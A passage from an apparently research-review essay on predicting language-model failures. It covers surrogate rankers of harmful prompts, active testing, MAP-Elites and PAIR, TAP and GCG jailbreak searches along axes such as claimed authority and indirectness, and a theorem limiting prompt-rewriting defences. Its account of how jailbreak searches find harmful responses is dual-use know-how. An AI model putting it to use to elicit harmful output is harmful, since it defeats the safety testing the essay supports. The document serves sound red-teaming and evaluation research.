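The two middle rows give the cleanest comparison because they differ only in the choice of examples. The examples the surrogate chose nearly doubled the failure rate in one case and more than quadrupled it in the other. So when another model wrote new questions from these examples, the new questions kept at least some of what made the originals hard.

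The first and last rows show weaker results for guided search. On StrategyQA, topic-guided search found fewer failures than unguided generation, 26.0% against 30.3%, although Huang and colleagues write that their methods consistently outperform unguided generation. The unguided questions were much more alike, so Gemini 3 Pro may have found one type of question that its target handles badly. With tuned embeddings, topic guidance reached 33.0%, slightly above the unguided rate. The exception also seems specific to Gemini 3 Pro as the question writer. When Huang and colleagues tried five other models in that role, unguided generation never exceeded 15.1%, and topic guidance beat it by a wide margin each time.

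The question writer also supplies the answer key, so some apparent failures could be faults in the questions. Huang and colleagues checked 80 questions by hand and found the key wrong for eight. On most of those eight, the target had made the same mistake, so its wrong answer was counted as correct. But one of the failures they print is on a question about splitting 85 jelly beans equally between two bowls, which has no whole-number answer.

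The claim about ranking again has the best support, and the newly written questions go slightly beyond the pool. In the pool tests, though, Huang and colleagues compare the surrogate only with random choice. Because other models' scores were so informative for estimating averages, they could also have compared it with a simple list of the questions that most other models get wrong.

It is also unclear how far results on reasoning errors apply to harmful responses, since regularity in one doesn't imply regularity in the other. A model gives a wrong answer because it can't find the right one. When it helps with a harmful request, it usually could have refused, and the failure comes from how safety training shaped that choice.

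### Failures that five samples miss

Broadwater and Broadwater (September 2026) do study harmful responses, starting from the problem that a few samples can miss a prompt's failures. A prompt with a 1% chance of failing on each response has a 4.9% chance of showing at least one failure in 5 responses and a 77.9% chance in 150, by the earlier formula, 1 − (1 − p)^N.

The test used all 5,694 prompts in AIRBench, a benchmark of harmful requests organised by the risk categories in regulations and policies. Two small open models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3n E4B, each generated 5 responses to every prompt, and then another 150 in a separate run. A hidden failure is a prompt with no failure among the 5 responses and at least one among the 150.

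| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate over all responses, 5 per prompt | 7.50% | 0.63% |
| Failure rate over all responses, 150 per prompt | 7.54% | 0.63% |
| Prompts with a failure in the short run | 771 | 84 |
| Prompts with a failure in the long run | 1,554 | 290 |
| Prompts with no failure in the short run | 4,923 | 5,610 |
| Hidden failures among them | 790 (16.0%) | 214 (3.8%) |

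The long run doubled the number of prompts with a known failure for Qwen and more than tripled it for Gemma, but it added almost no information about the overall failure rate.

Broadwater and Broadwater then tried to predict which of the apparently safe prompts were hidden failures. They trained boosted trees on the results of the short run, using a 1,024-number embedding of each prompt and 35 simple text measures, such as length, readability and keyword counts. AIRBench sorts its prompts into 314 groups by intent, and they put each group entirely in either the training data or the test data.

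For Qwen, 40.8% of the prompts in the top-ranked tenth were hidden failures, a lift of 2.54 (95% interval 2.30 to 2.81). For Gemma, 7.1% were, a lift of 1.87 (1.34 to 2.36). A tester who samples each prompt 150 times needs about 370 responses per hidden failure in Qwen's top tenth, compared with 935 for random prompts. For Gemma, the tester needs about 2,100 responses in the top tenth and 3,900 for random prompts.

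### Neighbours do most of the work

Simple rules matched much of this performance. The table gives the lift in the top tenth for seven ways of ranking the same prompts.

| Ranking rule | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Longest prompts first | 0.82 | 1.64 |
| Share of the 20 nearest training prompts with a failure | 2.31 | 1.82 |
| Similarity to the 5 closest failing training prompts | 2.40 | 1.68 |
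| Logistic regression, embedding and text measures | 1.63 | 1.54 |
| Boosted trees, text measures only | 2.48 | 1.12 |
| Boosted trees, embedding only | 2.44 | 1.73 |
| Boosted trees, embedding and text measures | 2.54 | 1.87 |

The rule based on the 20 nearest prompts found 183 of Qwen's hidden failures and 39 of Gemma's, while the trees with all these features found 201 and 40. The neighbour rule's result is the most direct evidence in the three studies that similar prompts fail at similar rates, because the rule uses no other information and the neighbours all come from different intent groups.

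Logistic regression assumes that risk rises steadily in one direction through the feature space. It did worse than the neighbour rules on both models, despite having more information. Several separate failure regions would produce this result, but so would overfitting, since the regression has 1,059 features and few failures to learn from.

The useful features differed between the models. The 35 text measures were nearly enough for Qwen, which suggests that much of its risk varies with the prompt's style or a few telltale words. They were almost useless for Gemma, yet putting the longest prompts first gave a lift of 1.64. Gemma's figures depend on a few dozen prompts, so the differences may be partly due to chance. Broadwater and Broadwater did not test whether any method was significantly better than another, and they describe the comparison of feature sets as exploratory.

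The comparison doesn't include the kind of rule that did so well against BlenderBot, because none of the 35 text measures is a toxicity or harmfulness rating. The surrogate might therefore have learned mainly how harmful each request looks. But the benchmark's own category labels gave lifts of only 1.25 and 1.50, which at least suggests that the surrogate did more than learn which topics are risky.

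### False alarms and missed failures

Errors by the judge, GPT-4o mini, especially affect hidden failures, because a single false alarm in 150 responses is enough to create a hidden failure. One of the two researchers labelled 200 responses without seeing the judge's labels and agreed with it on 80.0% of them (kappa = 0.598). Of the 90 responses that the judge had flagged, the researcher considered 17 harmless.

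Those 200 responses included far more failures than a random sample would, so they don't give the judge's error rate for the whole study. But even if the judge wrongly flagged only one harmless response in 1,000, about 14% of prompts that never fail would still show up as failures in the long run. The rate must be well below that for Gemma's responses, since only 3.8% of its prompts showed up as failures. Qwen's 16.0% leaves room for a higher rate. The surrogate was also trained on the same judge's labels, so part of its lift may come from predicting which prompts lead to responses that the judge mislabels.

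The surrogate's top tenth left out most of the hidden failures, 74.6% of Qwen's and 81.3% of Gemma's. Even a perfect ranking would have left out 38% of Qwen's, because the top tenth held only 493 prompts and Qwen had 790 hidden failures. Among the nine tenths of Qwen's prompts that the surrogate ranked lower, 13.3% were hidden failures, only slightly less than the 16.0% among all its prompts. For Gemma the figures were 3.4% and 3.8%. The ranking is useful to a tester who can examine only some of the prompts, but it is almost no help to an auditor who wants to declare the rest safe.

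A smaller test on the 313 StrongREJECT prompts is too sparse to add much. Broadwater and Broadwater sampled Qwen 5 times per prompt and then 20 more times, with and without a standing instruction to refuse harmful requests, and scored the responses with two judges.

| Condition and judge | Hidden failures | Found in the top tenth | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety instruction, same judge as before | 2 | 1 | 4.98 |
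| Safety instruction, StrongREJECT criteria | 8 | 2 | 2.46 |
| No safety instruction, same judge as before | 21 | 3 | 1.41 |
| No safety instruction, StrongREJECT criteria | 16 | 2 | 1.25 |

The lift of 4.98 comes from finding one failure out of two. In the third row, the surrogate found three of the 21 failures, and random choice would have found about two. All four 95% intervals are consistent with no improvement over chance.

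This is still the strongest of the three studies on harmful failures. It measures ranking on requests outside the surrogate's training data and compares the surrogate with nearest neighbours. Broadwater and Broadwater use the scores only as a ranking and don't check whether they are accurate as probabilities. They also sampled at temperature 0.2, where responses vary little, and did not hold out attack families or test the surrogate on a model other than the one it was trained on.

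### Surrogates for estimating an average

A surrogate can also help measure a model's average error with fewer labelled answers, an approach called active testing. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (Berrada, Kossen and colleagues, 2025) makes this practical for large models by using a small language model as the surrogate. The surrogate receives a few labelled examples but no further training. It then gives probabilities for the right answer to every question, and the tester is more likely to pick questions where these probabilities disagree with the tested model's answer. Weights based on each question's chance of selection remove the resulting bias from the average.

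On four text classification tasks, this lowered the estimation error by a median of 32% compared with random sampling. A surrogate with 7 billion parameters could help test a target with 70 billion.

Berrada and colleagues also tried using the surrogate's predictions in place of the missing labels. With one exception, this did much worse than using the predictions only to choose questions. A surrogate can therefore be good enough to choose tests even when it is too inaccurate to replace them. This fits the results on hidden failures, where the ranking was useful but a low rank was poor evidence of safety.

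Their clearest failure came from bad labels. On a set of film reviews, the larger surrogate did poorly at testing a 70-billion-parameter model. Berrada and colleagues inspected the 45 reviews on which that model seemed most badly wrong and found that 75% were mislabelled. Removing those 45 reduced the problem, and removing all 136 reviews above a lower error threshold, 67% of which were mislabelled, eliminated it. A search for a model's worst errors will also tend to find mislabelled examples, just as a search for harmful responses finds harmless ones that the judge wrongly flagged.

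Active testing of this kind does not carry over directly to harmful requests. It uses the surrogate to predict the right answer, which is unknown in a classification task. With a harmful request, the tester usually knows the right behaviour in advance but not what the model will do.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, extend the approach to tasks where the model writes free text. They measure how much the meaning of a surrogate model's answers varies between tries, group the questions by this measure, and test more questions in the groups where they expect scores to vary most. If a model fails 50% of the time on half of all prompts and 1% of the time on the other half, single results have a standard deviation of 0.5 in the first group and about 0.1 in the second, so the most precise estimate comes from running five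 tests in the first group for every one in the second. Liu and colleagues report up to 28% less squared error than random sampling, and an average saving of 22.9% of the test budget. The same allocation could reduce the number of tests needed to measure a model's rate of harmful responses, if a surrogate can identify the groups.

### How much the prompt reveals

The surrogates for offensive and harmful responses were given only the prompt, which may limit how well any of them can do. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) tests several classifiers on whether a whole exchange is unsafe. Given only the prompt, four fine-tuned classifiers scored 0.38 to 0.51 on area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is a perfect ranking. The best classifier got almost all of its improvement from reading the response. But the researchers trained these classifiers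 on prompts and responses together, and they note that one trained on prompts alone might do better, so these scores are not an upper limit for a surrogate.

Huang and colleagues also found that combining the embedding of each question with an embedding of the target's written reasoning reduced the error of their estimate on six of seven datasets. This saves less work than predicting from the prompt alone, because the tester must still generate the response and avoids only judging it.

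None of these studies fits a surrogate to the harmful responses of a frontier model. ProEval tests the strongest models, including GPT-5, but it predicts incorrect answers rather than harmful ones. On GPT-5, topic-guided search with tuned embeddings found failures on 18.9% of StrategyQA-style questions, compared with 5.1% for unguided generation, so this kind of search still seems to have some use on stronger models.

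Harmful responses may be harder to predict in strong models because they are rarer. Gemma's short run produced about 180 failing responses out of 28,470, spread over 84 prompts, and the surrogate trained on them had a lower lift than the one for Qwen. A model that failed a tenth as often would produce only about 18 failing responses for training. The tester could add known attacks or use results from weaker models, but either would help only if the pattern of failures carries over to the model being tested.

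## Maps of failure regions and the claim of basins

The surrogate studies use nearby prompts to predict failures without mapping the failure landscape. Munshi and colleagues mapped it in February 2026, and they make the strongest published claim for smoothness. They argue that failures form basins, which are connected regions where varied prompts lead to similar harmful results, and that the landscape has "a learnable, continuous structure". If they are right, the first premise holds in a strong form, even with each prompt described by only two features.

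### How MAP-Elites builds a map

Their method is MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune introduced in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (2015). An ordinary search returns the best solution it finds. MAP-Elites returns the best of each kind, such as the fastest robot for every combination of height and weight. Munshi and colleagues used it to look for the most harmful prompt at each combination of indirectness and claimed authority:

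1. Divide the two ratings, which both run from 0 to 1, into a grid of 25 × 25 = 625 cells, each 0.04 wide.
2. Start with 100 prompts on varied harmful topics. A language model rates each prompt, and the ratings determine its cell.
3. Send the prompt to the target model and have the judges score the response.
4. Keep the prompt if its cell is empty or if it scored higher than the prompt already there. Otherwise discard it.
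5. Pick one of the kept prompts, alter it, and go back to rating and scoring. Half of the alterations push the prompt along one of the two axes. The rest include paraphrasing it and combining it with another prompt.

After 15,000 rounds, the map shows the highest harm score found in each cell. The judges, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, rate every response in ten categories of harm, and the harm score is the highest of the ten ratings.

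Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues had already collected attacks this way in *Rainbow Teaming* (2024), using a grid of ten risk categories and ten attack styles. After 2,000 rounds against Llama 3 8B, about 92% of the grid's 100 prompts produced a response that GPT-4 classed as unsafe. The researchers wanted varied attacks for testing and retraining models, and claimed nothing about smoothness. Their axes would hardly allow it, since "role play" is no nearer to "misspellings" than to any other style. With continuous ratings, it makes sense to ask whether neighbouring cells have similar scores.

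### Three models, three maps

| Model | Cells filled | Cells above 0.5 | Share of filled cells | Mean score | Peak score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 394 | 370 | 93.9% | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 227 | 146 | 64.3% | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 452 | 0 | 0% | 0.47 | 0.50 |

Munshi and colleagues describe Llama's map as a single massive basin. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, fails mostly at low indirectness and along the edge where claimed authority is highest, with safe cells mixed in. Munshi and colleagues call its landscape rough and fragmented, and write that small changes in the two ratings can flip the model between harmful and harmless responses.

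This is hard to reconcile with their general claim. Two of the three maps are nearly uniform, and a uniform map is smooth whatever the features are. The only map with many failing cells and many safe ones is rough.

All three maps also have narrow horizontal bands where the score changes abruptly at certain levels of claimed authority. Llama's score dips at authority levels of about 0.35, 0.55 and 0.80. Munshi and colleagues infer that models have thresholds for recognising authority, which change how readily they comply. But crossing a threshold should change the score once and leave it changed, whereas Llama's score returns to a high level after each dip.

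### What a cell records

Because each cell keeps only the worst result of many attempts, a low failure rate is enough to fill most of a map with failures. Llama's map had about 38 attempts per filled cell. If these were spread evenly, a uniform failure rate of 7% would put a failure in about 94% of the cells. GPT-OSS-20B's map, with 66 attempts per cell, would need a uniform rate of only about 1.6% to show failures in 64.3% of its cells. The true rates may well be far higher, but the map can't distinguish a model that fails on nearly every prompt from one that fails on 7% of them.

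Luck adds to this because MAP-Elites scores each prompt only once before keeping or discarding it. The target models ran at temperature 0.7, so a prompt that fails once may not fail again. A prompt that fails 5% of the time can keep its cell for the rest of the search after a single failure. *Empirical analysis of PGA-MAP-Elites for Neuroevolution in Uncertain Domains* (2022) warns that "lucky" solutions can displace ones that are better on average. *Approximating Gradients for Differentiable Quality Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that, in robot simulations, solutions from MAP-Elites performed worse when run again than the map had recorded.

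The word "basin" also implies that the prompts in a region lead to similar results, but the maps don't show this. Because the harm score is the highest of ten category scores and the two ratings don't depend on the topic, two neighbouring cells can both score 1.0 when one response helps with fraud and the other contains hate speech. A tester could compare the responses, for instance by checking whether neighbouring cells fail in the same category more often than distant ones.

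It is also unsurprising that Llama's failing cells are connected. When 93.9% of filled cells fail, almost every failing cell will touch another one even if the failures are scattered at random. For GPT-OSS-20B, Munshi and colleagues don't report how often the filled neighbours of a failing cell also fail. A rate well above 64.3% would mean that the failures cluster on the grid.

### The search method changes the map

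Munshi and colleagues also ran other searches with the same budget and placed the resulting prompts on the same grid. PAIR uses an attacking language model to refine its prompts repeatedly, TAP explores a branching tree of such refinements, and GCG optimises a string of characters appended to the prompt. For GPT-OSS-20B, the map varied considerably with the search method.

| Search method | Cells filled | Cells above 0.5 | Share of filled cells |
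|---|---|---|---|
| MAP-Elites | 227 | 146 | 64.3% |
| PAIR | 395 | 73 | 18.5% |
| TAP | 160 | 68 | 42.5% |
| GCG | 217 | 0 | 0% |
| Random prompts | 5 | 3 | 60% |

The model is the same in every row, yet the share of failing cells runs from 0% to 64.3%. Munshi and colleagues take this as a strength of MAP-Elites, which finds more failures per filled cell. That is a good reason to use it for finding failures, but it means that 64.3% describes the model and the search together. (One of the corresponding figures for Llama must be a mistake, since it gives GCG 173 failing cells when only about 45 were filled.)

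Mouret and Clune give two reasons why a cell can stay empty: no solution with those features exists, or the search failed to find one. MAP-Elites left 398 of the 625 cells empty for GPT-OSS-20B, and the second reason applies to many of them. PAIR filled 168 more cells on the same model, and MAP-Elites filled 452 when the target was GPT-5-Mini. These results show that many of the empty cells can hold prompts, because a prompt's cell depends on the prompt's own ratings and not on the target's response. The empty cells are therefore weak evidence of the more complex landscape that Munshi and colleagues suggest they may indicate.

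GPT-5-Mini's lack of failing cells seems to depend less on the search, because three different searches of 15,000 queries each failed to find one. It still doesn't bound the worst case, since the map covers only 72% of the grid. Shihab and Afrin (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, tested what such a map can guarantee on an artificial 24 × 24 grid where they knew how bad every cell was. Their search reached 96% of the cells, but after they repaired all of those, the worst remaining cell was still 62% as bad as the worst one at the start.

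Shihab and Afrin prove that a worst-case guarantee needs two numbers besides the test scores: a Lipschitz constant and the largest distance from any possible input to the nearest tested one. The worst score is then at most the highest tested score plus the product of these two numbers. For example, Bhatt and colleagues estimated a Lipschitz constant of 6.13 for GPT-5-Mini from a small map with 14 filled cells. Neighbouring cells are 0.04 apart, so a cell next to one that scored 0.50 could score as high as 0.50 + 6.13 × 0.04 = 0.75. Even this limit is too optimistic, because the distance has to reflect everything that affects the score, and the distance between cells does not. Two prompts on different topics can share a cell, and testing one puts no limit on the other's score.

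### Coordinates from a language model

A prompt's place on the map depends on a language model's ratings, and language models tend to favour certain numbers. In *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026), a judge scoring on a scale from 6.2 to 7.2 gave exactly 7.0 in 58.5% of cases.

This could explain the horizontal bands, though no one has tested it. Suppose the rater often gives authority scores of 0.3 and 0.8 and seldom anything in between. The rows of the grid at 0.3 and 0.8 would then receive many attempts and the rows between them few. A cell with more attempts tends to have a higher maximum, so the map would show bands even if authority had no effect on the target. All three maps have bands, as we would expect if they came from a shared rater, but the bands are not all in the same places. Llama's score dips at an authority score of about 0.80, within one of GPT-OSS-20B's high bands,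 so the rater is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

Publishing the number of attempts per row would help to settle this, as would rating the prompts again with another model. *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (2026) found that different models prefer different numbers, so bands caused by the rater should move if the rater changes.

Random variation in the ratings is a separate problem. A cell is only 0.04 wide, so a prompt rated 0.30 one time and 0.35 the next changes cells. Flageat and Cully (2020) note in *Fast and stable MAP-Elites in noisy domains using deep grids* that algorithms of this kind are very sensitive to noise in both the coordinates and the scores. Noise in the ratings can make a landscape look rougher than it is, by putting similar prompts in different cells, or smoother, by spreading prompts from one region over several cells.

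### The ceiling at 0.50

A peak score of 0.50 appears suspiciously often. MAP-Elites, PAIR and TAP all peaked at 0.50 on GPT-5-Mini, and so did GCG on GPT-OSS-20B, where every other method reached at least 0.97. When Bhatt and colleagues collected new data on GPT-5-Mini, the peak was again exactly 0.50. Munshi and colleagues attribute GPT-5-Mini's ceiling to its strong alignment.

The scoring rule may be producing it instead. For each category, the judge gives a verdict of safe or unsafe and also a confidence. Munshi and colleagues don't give a formula for combining the two into a score. Suppose the score is half the verdict (0 for safe, 1 for unsafe) plus half the judge's confidence in that verdict. A response that the judge is certain is safe then scores

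0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.50,

and no response with a safe verdict can score higher. This is a guess about the formula, but it would explain why the ceiling is exactly 0.50 and why it doesn't depend on the search method.

Two judges who always disagreed would also average 0.50, but Bhatt and colleagues used a single judge and got the same peak. A judge might also favour 0.5 for borderline responses. The raw verdicts would show which explanation is right.

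If the guess is correct, GPT-5-Mini still has no failing cells, and its result may look even better. But its map would no longer show what Munshi and colleagues call "uniform moderate deviation". The scores, mostly between 0.39 and 0.50, would measure the judge's confidence that the responses were safe, and the search would have kept the prompts where that confidence was highest. Bhatt and colleagues lowered the threshold to 0.30 for this model, which made 7 of their 14 cells count as unsafe. Those cells might contain ordinary refusals.

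Another map has a plateau that comes from how the judge assigns scores. Mitra (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety*, used MAP-Elites on four models with a judge that looks for refusal phrases. This judge gives any ambiguous response a fixed score of 0.4, which was Claude 3.5 Sonnet's best score for every type of attack. Its map is flat because the judge put the best response of every type into the same category, although the responses could have differed a good deal.

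### Whether a surrogate could learn the map

A landscape is learnable if a surrogate can predict results it hasn't seen. Munshi and colleagues fit a Gaussian process with a Matérn kernel to the filled cells to estimate scores in the empty ones. They report no test of its predictions on held-out cells, and their evidence for learnable structure is how the plotted surfaces look.

The missing test would be easy to run by hiding a fifth of the filled cells, fitting the surrogate to the rest and comparing its predictions with the hidden scores. It would be informative only for GPT-OSS-20B, because always predicting a failure is right for 93.9% of Llama's cells and always predicting no failure is right for all of GPT-5-Mini's. On GPT-OSS-20B, the surrogate would have to be more accurate than always making the same prediction, which is right for 64.3% of cells, and more accurate than copying the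 score of the nearest filled cell.

A good score on this test would still be ambiguous, because neighbouring cells often contain related prompts. Half of the alterations push an existing prompt along one of the axes, so a successful prompt can spread across the grid as a series of variants. Vassiliades and Mouret (2018), in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation*, argue that the best solutions in different cells are likely to have much in common and occupy a small part of the search space. Similar scores in adjacent cells may then reflect one attack that still works when reworded. This would be a real regularity, but a much narrower one than a smooth landscape over all prompts with those ratings. To tell the two apart, a tester would have to hold out every descendant of a given seed prompt.

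A more direct check would be to set the archive aside, write new prompts on varied topics for each cell, sample several responses to each prompt and record the failure rate. *RainbowPlus* (2025) comes closer to this by keeping many prompts per cell instead of one, but it keeps only prompts that score above a threshold, so its archive can't be used to calculate the failure rate either.

### What follows if the landscape is continuous

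Continuity would limit a defence that some developers use, a program that rewrites risky prompts into safe ones before the model receives them. Bhatt and colleagues, a group that includes most of the people who made the maps, proved in April 2026 that a certain kind of rewriter can't make every output safe.

Let f(x) be the harm score for prompt x, τ the threshold, and D(x) the prompt that the rewriter produces from x. The theorem assumes that

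- the space of prompts is connected, meaning all in one piece;
- f is continuous, and some prompts score below τ and others above it;
- D is continuous, so that similar prompts get similar rewrites;
- D leaves every prompt that scores below τ unchanged.

Then there is a prompt z that scores exactly τ and that the rewriter leaves unchanged.

The proof uses a sequence of safe prompts that approaches a prompt on the edge of the safe region. The rewriter D leaves every prompt in the sequence unchanged, and because D is continuous, it also leaves the edge prompt unchanged. Because f is continuous, the edge prompt's score is exactly τ. Connectedness guarantees that the safe region has such an edge. Bhatt and colleagues checked the proof in Lean, a language for computer-verified mathematics.

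The result also holds if the rewriter rewords safe prompts, as long as their scores stay the same. If rewording shifts those scores by up to ε, some prompt still scores at least τ − ε after rewriting.

The conclusion is weaker than it may sound. A prompt that scores exactly τ is on the threshold and not above it, so by the usual definition it isn't a failure. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem is harmless in practice if responses at the threshold are harmless. To prove that some prompts stay above the threshold, they need a further condition,

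G > ℓ(K + 1).

G is how steeply the score rises as it crosses the threshold. K is the rewriter's Lipschitz constant, and ℓ is the largest change in score per unit of distance between a prompt and its rewrite. The condition holds when the score rises steeply at the threshold but changes slowly in the directions the rewriter moves prompts.

A sensible rewriter would instead move an unsafe prompt straight across the border. Bhatt and colleagues estimated from Llama's map that G is about 5 and ℓ is about 1 for a hypothetical rewriter that picks the nearest safe prompt. With K = 1, the condition holds, since 5 > 2. But they measured ℓ for nearly the same kind of rewriter on a map of GPT-3.5 Turbo and got 23.63, the steepest slope anywhere on that map, and the condition failed.

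The theorem covers only rewriters, so Bhatt and colleagues exclude safety training, changes to the model's design, filters on the model's responses, human review, and blocklists or classifiers that reject a prompt. They show with small examples that each remaining assumption matters. For example, if prompts lie on a line from 0 to 1 and each one's score equals its position, with τ = 0.5, a rewriter that sends every prompt from 0.5 upwards to position 0 makes everything safe and leaves the safe prompts unchanged. The theorem doesn't apply to this rewriter because it isn't continuous.

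A jump in the landscape can have the same effect. If every prompt up to and including 0.5 scores 0 and every prompt beyond it scores 1, a rewriter can move all the unsafe prompts back to 0.5. This rewriter is continuous, changes no safe prompt and leaves no failures.

Real prompts are separate strings of characters, so they don't form a connected space. Bhatt and colleagues therefore apply the theorem to continuous functions fitted to tested prompts. They assume nothing about the model's behaviour between those prompts, so the result shows nothing about it. They also prove a version for finite sets of prompts, in which a rewriter that makes every prompt safe must turn at least two prompts into the same one. A defence can easily meet this condition by replacing every harmful request with the same harmless prompt.

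### Checking the theorem against real maps

The theorem is proved, but experiments could still show whether its assumptions fit real models. The published checks do little to test this.

In one check, Bhatt and colleagues used a rewriter that changes nothing. Such a rewriter must leave every unsafe cell unsafe, as the theorem predicts, and all 66 unsafe cells on their GPT-3.5 map stayed unsafe. In another check, simulated rewriters moved prompts from cell to cell on the map. Moves of up to one cell left 55 cells unsafe, moves of up to three left 29, and moves of up to eight left none. These rewriters aren't continuous, so their success doesn't contradict the theorem. It suggests that giving up continuity may have little downside, though the simulation didn't involve rewriting any text.

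A third check avoids the circularity. Bhatt and colleagues fitted a Gaussian process to the map and moved every prompt almost along its contour lines, at 89.5 degrees to the direction in which the score falls fastest. The theorem implied that three cells had to stay unsafe, and all three did, along with 65 others. But few developers would build a rewriter that moves prompts so little toward lower scores, and the continuity came from the fitted surface.

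They also tested a bound on how far any rewriter can lower scores near the unchanged prompt z. If the landscape has Lipschitz constant L, then

f(D(x)) ≥ τ − L · K · d(x, z).

With L = 2, K = 1 and τ = 0.5, a prompt at distance 0.1 from z must score at least 0.3 after rewriting. With L = 23.63, the bound falls below zero beyond a distance of 0.021, even for K = 1. Bhatt and colleagues measure distance between grid cells, which are 0.04 apart, so the bound is negative at every cell other than z. Harm scores are never negative, so the fact that the bound held on all 82 filled cells is no evidence of smoothness.

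The measured slopes are more informative than the tests, and they are evidence against smoothness. On a grid with cells 0.04 apart and scores between 0 and 1, the steepest possible slope is 25. The GPT-3.5 map reached 23.63, so at least one pair of adjacent cells differs by about 0.95. Among the cells along the border between safe and unsafe, even the score closest to the threshold of 0.5 was 0.375 away from it. Bhatt and colleagues say this gap vanishes on a finer grid, but it would do so only if the landscape is continuous, which is the point in question. Noise in the scores and ratings could also produce such differences, so they don't prove that the landscape is discontinuous.

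Bhatt and colleagues also prove a minimum size for basins. A failure region that contains a point with score f(p) must be at least 2(f(p) − τ)/L across. For a score of 1, a threshold τ of 0.5 and the steepness measured on this map, L = 23.63, continuity guarantees a width of only 0.042, or about one grid cell.

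## Evidence of abrupt changes and scattered failures

Failure regions only one grid cell wide would be almost as hard to predict as isolated points, and several lines of research suggest that models' behaviour can change that abruptly. Removing two colons from a prompt can change a model's accuracy by almost 80 percentage points. A model can refuse a harmful request on one try and comply on the next. Details of a scenario affect whether AI agents act against their users' wishes. When stronger models get hard tasks wrong, their errors often vary between attempts.

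If these findings describe where failures lie, testing a prompt reveals little about its neighbours. The success of surrogates so far is only partial evidence against this, since they missed most of the hidden failures and researchers have tried them on harmful responses only from small or old models.

### Three causes of apparent roughness

Suppose a tester finds that one prompt fails and that another, almost identical, does not. There are three possible causes:

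- Random sampling. The two prompts have the same failure probability, and the results differ by luck. If both fail half the time, one response to each will give different results 50% of the time.
- A missing feature. The prompts differ in something that affects the model but that the feature map leaves out.
- A real jump. The failure probability changes abruptly between prompts that are close together in every feature map the tester has tried.

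To check whether a gap between two prompts comes from random sampling, the tester can collect 100 new responses to each. If both prompts fail half the time, their measured rates will seldom differ by more than 14 percentage points. The responses have to be new because a pair chosen for its large gap probably has a gap exaggerated by chance. For example, if a tester collected 20 responses per prompt for 1,000 pairs of prompts that all fail half the time, about two pairs would show a gap of 50 points or more.

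If the gap persists, the tester can add a candidate feature, such as the topic, refit the surrogate, and check whether it predicts the gaps in held-out pairs.

| Cause | Gap after many new responses | Gap in unseen pairs, with better features | What the tester needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | Shrinks towards zero | None left to predict | More responses per prompt |
| Missing feature | Remains | Predictable | A better feature map |
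| Real jump | Remains | Not predictable so far | More tests near the border |

Calling a jump "real" is therefore provisional, since someone may later find a feature that predicts it. A jump can also be easy to learn, for instance if every request starts to fail at the same level of claimed authority. Jumps reduce a surrogate's accuracy most when they occur at different points for different requests.

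A judge's mistakes can look like any of the three causes, so the tester also has to check the labels. The cause of GPT-OSS-20B's fragmented map can't be determined, because each prompt got only one scored response and the two ratings don't include the topic. Mistral refuses requests about some social groups but not near-identical requests about others. These differences are better candidates for real jumps, though a feature for the group named might predict them.

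### Formatting and wording

The best-known evidence of roughness comes from *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, in which Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only prompt details that should not matter, such as colons, spaces, capital letters and numbering style. On one classification task, removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%.

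Sclar and colleagues also tested smoothness directly. For each of 24 tasks, they built 300 chains of three formats, each one edit away from the last, and counted how often accuracy rose twice or fell twice along the chain. If the three accuracies were unrelated, this would happen a third of the time, because two of the six possible orders steadily rise or fall. In a smooth landscape, the effects of two small edits roughly add up, so the second edit is about as likely to continue the first one's change as to reverse it, and the figure should be nearer to half. They found 32.4% for multiple-choice tasks and 33.6% for the others, close to the third expected from unrelated accuracies.

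Noise would also produce a third. Each accuracy came from 250 test items, so its standard error is about 3 points when accuracy is near 50%. The error in a comparison between formats is smaller if every format gets the same items. In a related test, 76% of single edits changed accuracy by less than 5 points, so noise could have hidden the direction of many of these changes.

The scoring rule is a bigger problem. For the chains, a response counted as correct only if it began with the expected answer, so an edit that led the model to write an introductory phrase first could make a right answer count as wrong. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 differently worded templates. When they scored Google's Gemma 2 on one set of science questions by the probabilities it gave to the answer options, its accuracy had a standard deviation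 of 28 points across templates. When a language model judged its written answers instead, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. They conclude that much of the reported sensitivity to wording comes from the scoring.

This is convincing for averages but less so for individual questions. Hua and colleagues also had people check the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. For 73% of the questions, the answers were either all right or all wrong. For the other 27%, at least one template changed the result. On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, this happened for 48% of the questions. The models always chose the most likely next word, so random sampling can explain little of this. The average can stay the same because some questions go from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. If harmful requests behave like this, a tester who tries one wording of each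 request can estimate the overall failure rate but can't conclude that any particular request is safe.

*Beyond Magic Words* finds that small paraphrases that keep a prompt's meaning often cause large swings in performance. *Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (2025) sets up the task of predicting which slight variations of a prompt will succeed, and reports that language models can write such variations but can't tell which are most effective. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2026), however, links stable results to two features of the prompt, specialist terms and explicit instructions about what to do. A program that rewrites prompts to add these features reduced the variance in code-writing performance by 40.7%. At least some of the sensitivity to wording therefore seems to occur because prompts lack one of these features. These findings all concern ordinary tasks, where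 a failure is a wrong answer.

### Two measured landscapes

Hintze (2025), in *Characterizing Fitness Landscape Structures in Prompt Engineering*, measured how quickly the performance of prompts becomes less similar as the distance between them grows. He gave Llama 3.2 two sets of prompts for finding errors in statements and scored each prompt on 100 test cases. For each set, he then computed the autocorrelation, the correlation between the scores of prompts a given distance apart.

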